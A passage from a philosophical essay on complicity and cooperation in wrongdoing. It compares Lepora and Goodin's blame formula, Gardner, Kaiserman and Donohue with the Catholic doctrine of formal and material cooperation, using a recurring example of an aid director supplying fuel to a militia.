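Kaiserman's account also covers helpers who put pressure on a principal. If someone threatens to kill a man unless he injures a third person, the man has no reasonable alternative, so the threat was sufficient for the injury in the sense that interests the law. The person who made it is fully responsible. If he merely hands over a knife, he is at most partially responsible, because the man could reasonably have done something else. (Kaiserman thinks that the answer is deliberately unclear for Shakespeare's Iago, whose lies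 drive Othello to murder.)

### Contributing from the outside

Gardner and Kaiserman say much more about causes than about what a helper has to know or want. Lepora and Goodin give the fullest account of both. In *On complicity and compromise*, they set three minimum conditions for complicity:

1. The helper contributes to the principal's act, and does so neither involuntarily nor by accident.
2. She knows that she is contributing, or is culpably ignorant of it.
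3. She knows that the principal's act is wrong, or is culpably ignorant of that.

A helper who meets these conditions has a case to answer, even if she turns out to have a complete defence. The conditions do not require her to share the principal's purpose or to join in what he does. Lepora and Goodin give the example of a householder who donates to a Boy Scout troop and so contributes to its project without joining the troop or acting together with it. They criticise Kutz for treating contributing and participating as the same thing, when in their view participating is only one way of contributing. Someone who writes a cheque to a violent group may intend only to hand over money, but that intention is enough if she foresees what the group will do with it.

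The director who sends all 500 litres to save herself a week of paperwork therefore meets all three conditions, although she is not complicit under Kutz's or Girgis's test. A director who never asked what the trucks were for might also meet the conditions. By "culpably ignorant", Lepora and Goodin mean that she could have discovered the fact and ought to have spent enough time and effort to do so.

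*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* treats the bank teller at gunpoint as complicit but not to blame, which fits these conditions badly. If his act was involuntary, he does not meet the first condition and is not complicit. Lepora and Goodin could say that coercion leaves his act voluntary enough for complicity but not for blame, or they could drop the claim that he is complicit.

### How much did the help add?

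Lepora and Goodin grade contributions in several ways, most importantly by how essential they are. *On complicity and compromise* calls a contribution definitely essential if all of the ways the wrong might happen depend on it, and potentially essential if some of them do. A back-up assassin whose colleague kills the target with the first shot was potentially essential, because the first gun might have jammed. Lepora and Goodin treat firing squads the same way. If four bullets strike a victim's heart at the same time, no single marksman's shot makes a difference, but each would have made one if the other three guns had jammed.

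They call the graded version of this idea *centrality*. It is the proportion of the ways the wrong might happen, each weighted by its probability, that depend on the contribution. For example, if the militia raids, there might be a 60 per cent chance that it will drive there on the agency's diesel, a 30 per cent chance that it will use a smuggler's, and a 10 per cent chance that the men will walk. The centrality of the agency's diesel would then be 0.6. If the agency sends only enough for the pump, the raiders may still siphon some off, but its centrality might fall to 0.1.

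These are judgments about the future. Lepora and Goodin evaluate a contribution by what the helper could have expected when she made it, because they think morality is supposed to guide people's actions and not just grade them afterwards. Gardner and Kaiserman ask whether the contribution actually helped. If a killer loses his gun on the way home and uses a knife instead, Kaiserman denies that the person who sold him the gun helped him kill. The two approaches lead to different verdicts on the clerk, whose can might have been useful but wasn't. Kaiserman's approach seems better suited to a court, which has to decide what a defendant did. The director needs the forward-looking measure because she has to choose between 200 litres and 500 before any of it is used.

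Lepora and Goodin say that centrality reflects both how large a contribution is and how likely it is to be essential, but the ratio captures only the second of these. It gives the chance that a raid will depend on the diesel, not the number of litres supplied. Halving the supply doesn't necessarily halve the agency's contribution, because the effect of each litre depends on how fuel turns into harm. Lepora and Goodin contrast ordinary bombing raids, in which each pilot's bombs usually kill some people whom nobody else's would have killed, with the firebombing of Dresden, in which so many planes took part that one fewer might have made no difference. Diesel can work in either way. If the militia will attack every village within range, an extra 50 litres might bring one more village within reach. If it needs 100 litres for one particular attack, cutting the supply from 300 to 150 won't prevent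 the attack, but cutting it from 150 to 50 may.

The timing and form of the help matter too. A contribution is more *proximate* if fewer chance events and choices separate it from the wrong, so fuel that arrives the night before a raid counts for more than fuel that arrives a month earlier. A contribution also counts for more if it is irreversible. If an agency sends 50 litres a week for four weeks instead of 200 litres at once, it can stop if the militia starts to misuse the fuel. In their précis of the book, Lepora and Goodin add that contributions differ in frequency. It would be strange to blame the agency more for splitting one delivery into four, so frequency should presumably matter only when it increases the total or makes the militia more reliant on the supply.

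The helper's part in planning the wrong also makes a difference. Lepora and Goodin describe two scientists, one of whom helps to plan a nuclear bomb while the other does a technical job on it purely for pay. Both are complicit, but their roles in the plan are very different. If the director advised the commander on which roads his trucks should take, she would be helping to plan as well as supplying fuel, and giving him fewer litres would not undo her part in the planning.

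### The formula

Lepora and Goodin combine their factors for judging blame in a formula, which the summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* reports as:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Suppose the director is fully responsible for what she sends, so her responsibility is 1, and the raids have a badness of 10. These numbers and those in the table are invented, and centrality represents the whole contribution.

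| Delivery | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 litres, by a director who does not want the raids | 0.6 | 0 | 6 |
| 200 litres, by the same director | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 500 litres, by a director who wants the raids to succeed | 0.6 | 4 | 10 |
| 200 litres, by the same director | 0.1 | 4 | 5 |

Sending less lowers blame by 5 points in both cases, because it reduces the first term of the formula and doesn't change the second. This removes most of the blame from the director who doesn't want the raids. The director who does want them is still almost as blameworthy after the cut as the other director was before it, and her score can't fall below 4 while she contributes anything.

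The algebra matches the verbal account in *On complicity and compromise* in several respects. If the helper acted involuntarily, or could not have known what she was contributing to, her responsibility is zero and so is her blame. Shared purpose has to be added, because if it multiplied the other factors, nobody who lacked the principal's purpose could be to blame. Badness refers to the wrong itself, not to the guilt of the person who commits it. *On complicity and compromise* gives the example of Sam, who induces Jim to shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but duress excuses him, so Sam is more blameworthy, a result the formula could not give if it derived Sam's blame from Jim's.

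The fit is poorer in two places. Taken alone, the formula blames someone who shares the principal's purpose but makes no contribution, whereas Lepora and Goodin deny that an act with no possible causal effect is complicity. So one has to check that there is a contribution before doing any arithmetic. This produces a jump. With a shared purpose of 4, a contribution of 0.01 gives a blame of 4.1, but a contribution of zero gives no blame for complicity at all. (The person may still deserve blame for what he wants.)

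The other difficulty is that the second term leaves out badness. Unless one builds it into the score for shared purpose, wanting a shoplifter to succeed adds as much blame as wanting a massacre to succeed. That is hard to reconcile with the authors' view that the badness of contributing to a wrong derives from the badness of the wrong. One could fix this by multiplying responsibility and badness by the sum of contribution and shared purpose, with shared purpose scored at 0.4 instead of 4. The table would be the same, which suggests that the example gives little reason to prefer either version.

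In the formula, a shared purpose makes the helper more blameworthy for her own act. Collins and de Haan, in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, separate the degree of someone's blame from its scope, meaning what she is to blame for, and argue that shared intentionality widens the scope to include other people's contributions to the harm. On their view, a driver who guides the trucks as part of a joint plan may be answerable for what the other raiders do, which is different from being more to blame for driving, and a single score for blame cannot record that difference.

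### What the numbers can settle

Lepora and Goodin present the formula as a "decision heuristic", not a way to calculate blame. This makes it a less serious objection that nobody can measure the badness of a raid or the extent of a shared purpose to one decimal place. Hugo Slim, who reviewed *On complicity and compromise* for *Ethics & International Affairs*, expected the approach to be useful well beyond humanitarian work.

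The numbers are more reliable for some comparisons than for others. If everything else stays the same, a smaller contribution to a bad act means less blame, whatever positive scales one chooses. The director is therefore less blameworthy if she sends 200 litres than if she sends 500. Comparing her with the clerk is much less secure, because the formula doesn't determine how much shared purpose should count relative to contribution. Suppose that his can had a potential contribution of 0.02 and that he shares the raiders' purpose to the extent of 4. His score is 4.2, which is less than the 6 points for a director who sends 500 litres without wanting the raids. But if one had chosen to score the same degree of shared purpose at 8, he would be the more blameworthy of the two.

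Another worry is that the formula leaves out why the helper acted. The book discusses doctors who treat patients whom others are torturing, and the Journal of Medical Ethics published its précis with responses by Henry Shue (on complicity and torture), Philippe Calain and Jonathan Marks. A doctor might treat a prisoner between interrogations, knowing that the prisoner will otherwise die and that the treatment will allow the interrogators to continue. Her contribution may be close to essential, and torture is very bad, so her score could be high even if she detests the interrogators and the prisoner begs her for help, which looks perverse. Lepora and Goodin can reply that the score measures only a pro tanto wrong, so a high score does not mean she should have refused. But calling the score "blameworthiness" is still a little misleading, because many people would deny that someone who did the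 right thing for good reasons is to blame.

### "If I don't do it, somebody else will"

Arms dealers sometimes defend themselves by saying that their customers would otherwise buy the weapons elsewhere. Gardner thinks this defence fails, even though he grants that the number of weapons sold might hardly change if one dealer left the business.

The dealer counts his own sales and his competitors' in one total, in which his sales cancel out theirs. Gardner replies that the dealer's own sales are different, because they are the ones he has to justify. He could justify them by pointing to the sales he prevents, but only if he made his own in order to prevent those. A dealer who sells arms to make money can't use his competitors' sales as an excuse. Gardner applies the same reasoning to the man who lent a burglar tools the burglar did not need. In the relevant sense, the man added a burglary to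 which he contributed and subtracted one to which he did not. He can rely on the subtraction only if it was among his reasons for lending the tools.

Suppose a smuggler would sell the militia 300 litres if the agency did not provide them, and would bring ammunition as well. A director who supplies the fuel to keep the smuggler away has a real argument, though it might not be good enough. If she supplied it to avoid paperwork, she cannot use that argument when somebody criticises her later. Whether she can justify what she did is a separate question from which outcome is better, so her reasons can matter even though the villagers are equally well off in both cases.

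On Kaiserman's account, helpers who are easily replaced have less to answer for. If guns are easy to find, the trader who sold the one used contributed only a little to the death. Lepora and Goodin's centrality has the same effect, because the raids depend on the agency's fuel in fewer of the possible cases when a smuggler is ready to supply it instead. These results are compatible with Gardner's, since a helper can have less to answer for and still have something to answer for.

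Together, however, they create a problem. Suppose ten suppliers each send the militia enough fuel for all its raids, and each dislikes the raids and wants only to be paid. No supplier's fuel is essential unless the other nine fail to deliver, so each supplier's centrality is close to zero. If nothing else raises their contribution scores, each bears hardly any blame, even though together they have given the militia ten times as much fuel as it needs.

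Lepora and Goodin can say that each contribution was potentially essential, which makes the suppliers complicit but does not make them very blameworthy. They could instead give more weight to proximity, or assess the ten suppliers as a group. An intention theory does no better here, because the suppliers are not trying to play a part in the raids. The plea that someone else would have helped is weak as a complete defence, but if blame is measured by differences in probability, it is hard to deny that the plea is a partial defence.

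### Silence

Suppose that a member of a company's board knows that the company is doing something seriously wrong and says nothing to his colleagues, the regulators or the press. He doesn't intend to help, and perhaps speaking up would have changed nothing. Donohue, in *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, thinks that he is nevertheless complicit, and that theories based on contribution or intention cannot explain why. (Donohue classes Lepora and Goodin with the intention theorists, but their book requires only a knowing contribution.)

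Donohue explains this by saying that people have duties concerning one another's deliberation, such as a duty not to lie and, in some circumstances, a duty to object. Someone who fails in such a duty regarding another person's wrong is complicit in it. The board member has a duty to object because of his position. A woman whose friend tells her about cheating on a spouse may acquire one from the conversation. Donohue draws on the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who argues that people have a duty to object to false or harmful statements even if the objection is unlikely to succeed, and that the strength of this duty depends partly on their social status and on what others do. A view based on contribution can consider status and what others do only so far as they affect what an objection would achieve. For Donohue, it also matters that speaking out is riskier for some people than for others.

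Most accomplices do something, which is an obvious difficulty for Donohue's view. A getaway driver is complicit because she drives, and seems so even if she never discussed the robbery. Donohue answers that actions also express opinions. If driving is a way of helping with a robbery, the driver has a reason to help only if the robbery is permissible, so by driving she acts as though it were. This breaches her duty to take reasonable care not to encourage false beliefs in others. The argument would be circular if she expressed approval only because she was complicit, since her approval could not then explain her complicity. Donohue avoids this by relying on the fact that the robbery's permissibility bears on whether to drive, which is true before anyone decides whether the driver is complicit.

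The driver might spend the whole journey telling the robber why he shouldn't do it. Donohue finds her complicit but reports that other people disagree, and takes this disagreement as support for the view, since it is equally unclear whether she has failed in her deliberative duty. This is not very persuasive, because she gets the robber to the bank just as quickly as if she had driven in silence. If the lecture makes a difference, it more plausibly affects how we judge her character than whether she was involved.

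Contribution theorists can also explain more silence than Donohue allows. Gardner thinks that failing to prevent a wrong can make someone complicit when he was well placed to prevent it, and a board member often is. Lepora and Goodin do not require that speaking up would in fact have worked, only that the silence could have contributed. Donohue notes that we are often not in a position to know that an objection would be useless. In those cases, the same uncertainty gives the contribution theorist grounds for saying that silence mattered, at least if omissions can be causes. (Donohue takes no position on whether they can, and suggests that even if they can, a theory of deliberative duties would still be needed to say which of them make people complicit.)

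Gardner would have to deny that silence is complicity when it could not possibly have had any effect, though he could still call it wrong. This implication seems acceptable. If nothing anyone says could change the friend's mind, the woman who keeps quiet may have failed in honesty or in friendship, but it is a stretch to say that she shares responsibility for the affair.

If the director sends exactly 200 litres, all of it goes into the pump, and she never mentions the raids, she has contributed nothing to them through the fuel. Donohue would still regard her as complicit if her position gives her a duty to object, and reducing the delivery further would not change that. On the contribution view, her silence matters only if an objection might have made a raid less likely, and she would have to weigh that chance against the risk that the commander would respond by shutting down the pump.

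## The Catholic doctrine of cooperation in wrongdoing

In 1679, Pope Innocent XI condemned the proposition that a servant does not sin mortally if he lends his shoulders, or carries a ladder, so that his master can climb through a window and violate a young woman, provided the servant helps because he fears ill treatment, angry looks or dismissal. A theory that judges helpers by their intentions might also excuse him, because he need not want what his master wants. A theory that judges them by their contributions would not excuse him, although his share of the blame might depend on how much his master needed the help. Flannery (2021) recounts in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil* how Catholic theologians developed a method that considers both intention and contribution.

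The doctrine's most influential author was Alphonsus Liguori (1696–1787), who spent much of his life hearing confessions in rural southern Italy. He called cooperation *formal* if it "contributes to the bad will of the other and cannot be without sin", and *material* if it contributes only to the other person's bad action, which the helper does not intend. Liguori permits material cooperation when the helper's act is good or indifferent in itself and she has a just reason proportionate to the gravity of the other person's sin and to how closely her help contributes to it. A confessor who follows him therefore weighs the helper's reasons only after establishing that she did not share the bad intention, because no reason could justify even slight help if she did.

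### What makes help formal

"Formal" refers to the form of an act, meaning whatever makes it the act it is. Grisez (1997), in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing*, takes this to be mainly the intention behind it, so that help is formal if and only if the helper and the principal share a bad intention. His example is two police officers whose job is to keep anti-abortion campaigners away from women entering a clinic. George has invested in the clinic and wants the abortions to go ahead. Jane opposes abortion but is afraid of losing her job. They act the same way, but in Grisez's view only George cooperates formally. By the same standard, the warehouse clerk who adds a can of fuel to help the raids cooperates formally, and the director who sends 500 litres to avoid a week of paperwork cooperates materially.

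Reluctant help can still be formal cooperation. Thomistica's *Some Simple Mistakes about Formal Cooperation* (2012) points out that intending something is different from wanting it, since otherwise nobody could be coerced into formal cooperation. In another of Grisez's cases, Christine runs an agency for temporary workers and hopes for a contract with a company that also expects prostitutes for its guests. She finds prostitution repugnant, so she arranges for an escort service to supply the women and only passes on the bills. Grisez holds that she cooperates formally, because she intends the escort service to do its part as her means of getting the contract. The driver who guides the militia's trucks in return for safe passage for a medical convoy is in much the same position.

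A helper can also cooperate formally while sharing only some of the principal's aims. Grisez imagines a man who tells a gang boss when flammable goods will arrive at a rival's warehouse. The boss wants revenge and the man enjoys watching fires, but both intend that the warehouse burn. More importantly for the director, sharing the commander's aim that the pump run does not involve her in his other aim.

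Flannery thinks that Liguori meant something broader than a shared intention, because Liguori wrote of contributing to the principal's bad *will*. Liguori condemned a servant who carries love letters to his master's mistress out of grave fear, although the servant need not share his master's intention. Flannery compares the servant to a medical student who opposes abortion but hands instruments to an abortionist to avoid failing his internship. The abortionist's intention gives sense to everything in the scene the student enters, down to the order of the instruments on the tray. A receptionist who keeps people out of the operating room, as he does during any procedure, is outside that scene because his work makes sense without the abortion.

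Catholic writers still disagree about this. *Shared Intention and Cooperation with Evil* (2018) reports that Charles Capps has defended a strict interpretation of Liguori against a more permissive one, and replies that his argument relies on a particular conception of sharing a bad intention. Innocent's condemnation doesn't settle the question. Flannery thinks the reference to mortal sin suggests that the servant's help was formal, but material cooperation can also be gravely wrong, and fear of angry looks is a poor reason for helping with such a crime.

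The two readings give different results for an agency worker who hates the militia's raid but, afraid for his job, fuels its trucks as they line up to leave. On Flannery's reading, this is probably formal cooperation, which nothing could justify. On Grisez's, it may be material cooperation, which a good enough reason could justify.

### Double effect

The principle of double effect is a test for acts that have both a good and a bad effect. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may defend himself with force that kills his attacker, provided that he intends to save his own life and uses no more violence than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a standard version by Joseph Mangan, published in 1949, with four conditions:

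1. The act is good, or at least indifferent, in itself.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

*Further Clarity on Co-operation and Morality* (Oderberg, 2017) derives the rules of cooperation from these conditions by treating the principal's wrong as the bad effect of the helper's act.

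Oderberg takes the requirement that the act be permissible in itself to exclude *immediate* cooperation, in which the helper carries out part of the wrong. In his example, Joe joins in a gang rape only because he is afraid of the gang. Oderberg thinks Joe acts wrongly even though he does not share the gang's intention. *Mediate* cooperation supplies the means or conditions for a wrong, as when someone hands over keys or holds a ladder. Delivering diesel is mediate cooperation, but guiding the trucks to the village is part of the raid, so Oderberg would condemn the driver for guiding them even if a militiaman had forced him to and he intended only to survive.

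Some Catholic writers are less strict. Grisez reports that many older seminary textbooks allowed immediate material cooperation when only property was at stake, as when bank employees open the vault for armed robbers. He thinks the employees do no wrong, because they choose only to do what the robbers demand in order to avoid being hurt or killed. The exception for property would not apply to the driver, since the raid threatens people's lives.

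The condition on intention excludes formal cooperation. The condition on means requires the benefit to come from the help itself and not from the wrong it serves. Oderberg describes a man who lends money for a boat to be used in people-trafficking because the trafficker will repay him double from the proceeds. The lender disapproves of the trafficking but uses it to make a profit.

Suppose the commander will shut off the pump unless the director sends him 500 litres of fuel. If she sends it, the town gets water because he keeps the bargain, not because of anything the raiders do, so she meets Oderberg's condition. But suppose he pays the pump's operators with what his men loot from the villages, and she sends the extra fuel so that he can keep paying them. The town then gets its water by means of the raids, and the condition would exclude the delivery even if she had no other way to keep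 the pump running.

There is some dispute about whether cooperation is an application of double effect. Barrera, in *Corporate Complicity in Economic Wrongdoing or in Collective Harms*, notes that Keenan and Kopfensteiner treat the two separately, because double effect concerns one person whose act has both good and bad effects, while cooperation involves two people and two acts. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem for Oderberg, since another person's act can be a foreseeable effect of one's own. But he has to add to the ordinary principle, which doesn't cover how closely one person's act is tied to another's.

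### How close and how necessary

Oderberg considers these ties when judging proportion, and his measures are much like those Lepora and Goodin use to grade blame. Help is *proximate* when few causal steps separate it from the wrong, even if the helper gives it long beforehand or far away. A man who sets up a roadblock weeks in advance so that a terrorist can plant a bomb undisturbed cooperates proximately if little else has to happen for the plan to succeed. Help can also be more or less *indispensable*. Giving a fraudster a password requires a stronger reason if nobody else could have supplied it than if he could easily have found it elsewhere.

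The helper needs a stronger reason when the wrong is graver and when the help is closer to it and more necessary. Oderberg describes a case at each extreme. In one, a man supplies an essential weapon for a murder to avoid a mild loss of face with his gang. In the other, a council employee will lose her job unless she finds someone to repair a shredder, which her boss wants to use on evidence of a petty offence. Several other people could have found a repairman, and her refusal would hardly have inconvenienced the boss.

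Closeness is relative. Handing a surgeon an instrument is closer to the operation than giving the anaesthetic, which is closer than bringing the patient a meal beforehand. Pouring diesel into the trucks' tanks is closer to the raid than delivering it to the militia's depot, which is closer than delivering it to the pump house, from which someone would have to steal it.

The director who sends 500 litres to avoid paperwork gives mediate but fairly proximate help, and if the militia has no other supplier, her help is close to indispensable. Her cooperation is material, but it is clearly unjustified because raids on villages are a grave wrong and a week of paperwork is a minor burden. If she sends the same amount because the commander would otherwise cut off the water, her help is just as proximate and necessary, but her reason is much better. Whether it is good enough depends on how many people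 would die without the pump and how much harm the extra fuel would do.

If she sends 200 litres to the pump house, her help to the raiders is remote. She may still be helping them, because a militia that would otherwise have bought the pump's fuel can spend the money on something else. Barrera makes this point about charities in North Korea, Myanmar and Darfur, whose help leaves repressive governments with more resources. He considers their cooperation justified because it prevents greater harms. Elsewhere he argues that even permissible cooperation can leave a helper with a duty to reduce the damage. A director who gives in to the commander's threat might therefore owe the villages a warning.

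Grisez doubts that the closeness of help to a wrong matters in itself. A secretary who types her employer's lies gives immediate cooperation, and so did Jesus when he carried his cross to Calvary, but Grisez does not conclude that either did wrong. He thinks closeness matters because it tends to go with other bad effects. The secretary may start by correcting grammar and end by making the lies more convincing. A purchasing agent who buys from growers who mistreat their workers may come to care less about the mistreatment. Helpers also make a wrong look respectable, damage their relations with its victims and lose credibility as witnesses against it. A director who meets the commander every Tuesday to hand over diesel risks all of these effects, even if each delivery is easy to defend on its own.

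Neither author offers a way to calculate proportion. Grisez denies that water, lives and friendships can be measured on a single scale, and recommends imagining oneself in the place of each group affected. This partly answers Flannery's complaint that the theory of cooperation has focused on the helper and the principal and left out the people they injure. The director would have to ask whether she would accept her reason for sending the fuel if she lived in one of the villages. When the helper is still in doubt, Oderberg recommends the safer choice, but it is not obvious which choice that is here, since refusing could leave the town without water.

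The number of litres affects this judgment because of the harm they are likely to do. The version of double effect in the New Catholic Encyclopedia also requires a person to avoid the bad effect if she can achieve the good one without it, and Barrera blames a helper who persists in *avertible* cooperation when a less harmful alternative would serve her purpose. So if the director can supply only the pump, she can't use the town's need for water to justify the other 300 litres.

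Some people become involved in a wrong only after it has been done. Barrera cites the theologian Cathleen Kaveny, who proposes the term *appropriation of evil* for cases that are better described as benefiting from a wrong than as helping with it. If the agency buys a looted generator from the militia at a bargain price, it has not contributed to the raid in which the militia took it. But the sale may encourage the next raid, in which case the agency is also cooperating in the ordinary sense.

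### Referrals and arms sales

The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Bioethics in Brief* applies these distinctions to medicine. The Centre, a Catholic institute in Oxford that closed in 2025, held that a doctor who objects to abortion may mention that a patient is always free to seek a second opinion, but may not make an *effective referral*, which means finding a doctor who is able and willing to perform the abortion. In the Centre's view, a doctor can make a patient aware of a source of information without intending that she use it, but a doctor who arranges the referral shares her intention to obtain an abortion. The Centre reached the same conclusion about a counsellor who promises a referral on condition that the woman attends counselling first, even if the counsellor hopes she will change her mind.

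Like Christine, the referring doctor leaves the objectionable work to somebody else but takes steps to ensure that somebody does it. One can test the distinction without relying on any view about abortion. Suppose the director refuses to supply fuel for the trucks and the commander asks what he should do now. If she answers that he is free to ask elsewhere, she has told him nothing he didn't know. If she calls traders until she finds one who has 300 litres in stock and will deliver to the depot, she has done much more for the raids, even though her agency has supplied no fuel.

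Whether her calls amount to *formal* cooperation is less clear. She might make them only to get the commander out of her office, and not care whether the fuel arrives. The Centre would presumably answer that she set out to find a willing supplier, whatever she hoped to gain from it. But this shows only that she intends to put him in touch with a trader. Showing that she intends the raids takes a further argument. In any case, wanting to get rid of the commander is nowhere near a proportionate reason for helping him raid villages.

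The Centre also considered a firm that sells arms to a government that habitually fights unjust wars. The government may use some of the weapons for legitimate self-defence, so the firm may be cooperating only materially. But the Centre thought the sale would probably be unjustified, given the government's record, the gravity of the harm, the closeness of the help and the message the sale sends. It was more lenient towards people who supply the arms manufacturer with metals, plastics or power, because these have many other uses and their suppliers may find it very difficult to avoid remote cooperation. Unlike the director, the arms firm cannot limit its help to the good purpose, because the government can use the same weapons for defence or aggression.

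These verdicts depend on moral premises that the doctrine of cooperation does not supply. The Centre said the same of double effect, which it thought could be used only with a sound understanding of moral norms. Someone who thinks abortion is permissible can accept the distinction between mentioning a second opinion and making a referral, yet see nothing wrong with the referral, and may even think that refusing to make one wrongs the patient. Almost everyone agrees that unjust wars are wrong, but people disagree about which wars are unjust.

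Oderberg takes as given an objector's sincere belief that the principal's act is wrong, and asks only whether the objector's help would be too closely tied to it. In the Hobby Lobby case of 2014, employers objected to paying for insurance that covered contraceptives they believed would destroy embryos. Oderberg classifies the help as material, mediate, dispensable and relatively proximate, and concludes that it would have been wrong if the employers were right about the contraceptives. Someone who rejects that premise can accept all four classifications without concluding that the help was wrong. His approach still puts some limits on what an objector can claim. A pacifist may sincerely object to typing letters of condolence to soldiers' families, but Oderberg denies that typing them would seriously implicate her in a war.

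### Do intentions affect what is permissible?

Everything so far assumes that a helper's intention can make her help wrong. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that this view confuses whether an act is permissible with whether doing it shows someone to be a bad person. She imagined a dying patient in great pain who wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. If his doctor dislikes him and relishes his death, Thomson thought, that is a serious fault in the doctor, but the patient shouldn't have to wait for a doctor with better intentions to come on duty.

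The philosopher T. M. Scanlon develops the point with an example in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. A military commander asks the Prime Minister whether he may bomb a munitions factory, knowing that the raid will kill some civilians and that their deaths will weaken support for the war. It would be strange for the Prime Minister to reply that it depends on whether the commander would intend the deaths or merely foresee them. To decide, she needs to know about the factory and the casualties.

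Scanlon has to explain why intention seems so important in other cases. If a hospital has only enough of a drug to save either one patient or five others, most people think it may save the five. If the five need organs instead, nobody thinks the hospital may withhold the drug from the one patient so that he dies in time for his organs to save them. The obvious explanation is that the doctors would intend his death in the second case and only foresee it in the first. Scanlon argues instead that other people's need for the drug justifies an exception to the duty to treat him, while their need for his organs doesn't. The doctors' intention reveals the reason they acted on, but the act is wrong because that reason is not good enough.

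Scanlon distinguishes between using a moral principle to guide a decision and using it afterwards to appraise how someone decided. This suggests that some of his conflict with Liguori is only apparent, because a confessor largely appraises past decisions. Scanlon could agree that George is worse than Jane. But Catholic writers also use the doctrine to advise people before they act, and Grisez is mainly concerned with a person's own future actions. If George asked whether he may keep the campaigners away from the clinic, Grisez would say no because of what George intends. Scanlon would consider the reasons for and against, which might well be the same for both officers.

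FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, replies that Thomson's objection misunderstands the role of intention in double effect, and reformulates the principle by distinguishing a type of act from a particular instance of it. One could develop this idea by saying that giving the drug is permissible if there is *some* acceptable plan on which a person could give it, such as relieving the patient's pain, whatever this doctor intends. This would avoid the absurd result about the patient. But it would also weaken the Catholic doctrine, because if Jane has an acceptable plan for guarding the clinic, it would be permissible for George to guard it too, and the ban on formal cooperation would no longer determine what he may do.

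Another reply is that Scanlon criticises a version of double effect that is easier to attack than the Catholic doctrine. According to Wołk, the version Scanlon criticises in his later book *Moral Dimensions* makes permissibility depend solely on intention. The Catholic doctrine clearly doesn't, since it condemns a great deal of unintended help. But this reply doesn't answer the Prime Minister example, which is a problem for anyone who thinks intention can make the difference between two otherwise identical acts.

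The dispute makes a difference to the director only in some cases. If she can send fuel for the pump alone, Scanlon and Oderberg can both tell her to send 200 litres and not 500, because the need for water doesn't justify the other 300. They disagree if she sends exactly what the commander's threat requires, and the water is a sufficient reason to send it, but she does so because she wants the raids to succeed. Oderberg would call her help impermissible, while Scanlon would say she may send the fuel but is doing it for a terrible reason. Thomson's point about the patient seems to apply here too, since it would be hard on the townspeople to make them wait for a director with better motives.

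### Choosing a description

A different worry is that the ban on formal cooperation is too easy to evade. The Anscombe Centre discusses a midwife at an abortion who tells herself she is merely passing instruments and intends only to keep her job. If she can describe her intention so narrowly, a getaway driver can say he intends only to drive, and almost nothing would count as formal cooperation.

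The Centre replied that the midwife leaves out her intention, however reluctant, to pass the right instruments at the right moment so that the doctor can perform the abortion. Helen Watt argues more generally in *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?* that all of a person's intentions count, including her chosen means as well as her further aims. A helper can't pick out her most respectable intention and call the others side effects. She also isn't the only authority on what she intended, since juries regularly infer people's intentions from what they said and did.

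This deals with the crudest redescriptions but doesn't solve the *problem of closeness*, which is how to tell a harm that is part of someone's means from one that merely accompanies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged. It also describes research by Joshua Knobe suggesting that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. For example, people may say that a man who diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to save a rare flower intended the death, but call it a side effect if he did it to save five people. This is awkward for the doctrine, because someone who already thinks abortion is wrong may find it obvious that the midwife intends it, while someone who doesn't may think she is only doing her job.

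In 1994, the Catholic bishops of the United States described cooperation as *implicitly* formal when the helper denies intending the wrong, but no other explanation can distinguish what she is doing from what the principal is doing. They added that immediate material cooperation without duress is equivalent to implicit formal cooperation. Grisez objects that this is a contradiction, because the same help would be both formal and material. He also thinks the bishops were writing from the point of view of an observer, who may have to infer the helper's intention. The helper already knows what she is trying to do, even if she doesn't admit it.

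Grisez's example of the secretary suggests a better test, which is to ask what the helper would count as doing her task well. He regards the secretary's help with her employer's lies as material as long as she just types what her employer dictates, and as formal when she changes a sentence to make a lie more believable. Similarly, if an agency worker delivers the number of litres on the order form, he has done his job whether or not the trucks reach the village. If he works out how much fuel they need to get there and back and fills the tanks accordingly, he is judging his work by whether the raid succeeds, and it is hard to believe him if he says he intends only to deliver diesel. The midwife is a harder case, because passing the right instrument at the right time is what the operation requires, but it is also what a competent assistant does.

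Even a helper who successfully redescribes her intention still needs a proportionate reason to help. Avoiding a week of paperwork would not justify a director in fuelling the raids, even if she convinced everyone that she never intended them. How the intention is described matters most when the reason for helping is very strong. If the commander threatens to kill twenty hostages unless a driver guides his trucks, a driver who shares the intention to raid may not do it on any version of the doctrine. If the driver intends only to save the hostages, Grisez's account leaves open whether he may guide the trucks, while Oderberg's still forbids it because guiding them is part of the raid.

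## Limiting help to what the justifying purpose requires

If the director can supply the pump without supplying the trucks, she should send 200 litres, and none of the theories of complicity gives her a reason to send more. They offer less guidance when the commander won't let her split the order, or when fuel for the pump makes the raids easier anyway. She then needs to know how much help her good purpose can justify. Help that stays within this limit is *scoped assistance*, and one can work out the limit in five steps:

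1. Name the justifying purpose.
2. Ask whether the help is *divisible*, meaning that she can split it so that it serves this purpose without serving the wrong.
3. Find the least help that achieves the purpose.
4. Weigh the purpose against whatever wrong this help would still advance.
5. Compare the result with refusing and with other ways of helping.

No single author proposes the whole sequence. Its parts come mostly from philosophers of war, who often have to judge projects with mixed aims, and from writers on prison doctors.

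### Where the steps come from

Principals sometimes describe two aims as one, which makes them hard to judge. In *Morally Heterogeneous Wars*, Bazargan (2013) imagines a government that lists as one of its war aims the annexation of two territories, only one of which it has a right to. He argues that these are two aims and that we should judge them separately. So if the commander asks for fuel "to keep the district running", the director should treat this as two requests, one for fuel to supply water and another for fuel to carry out raids.

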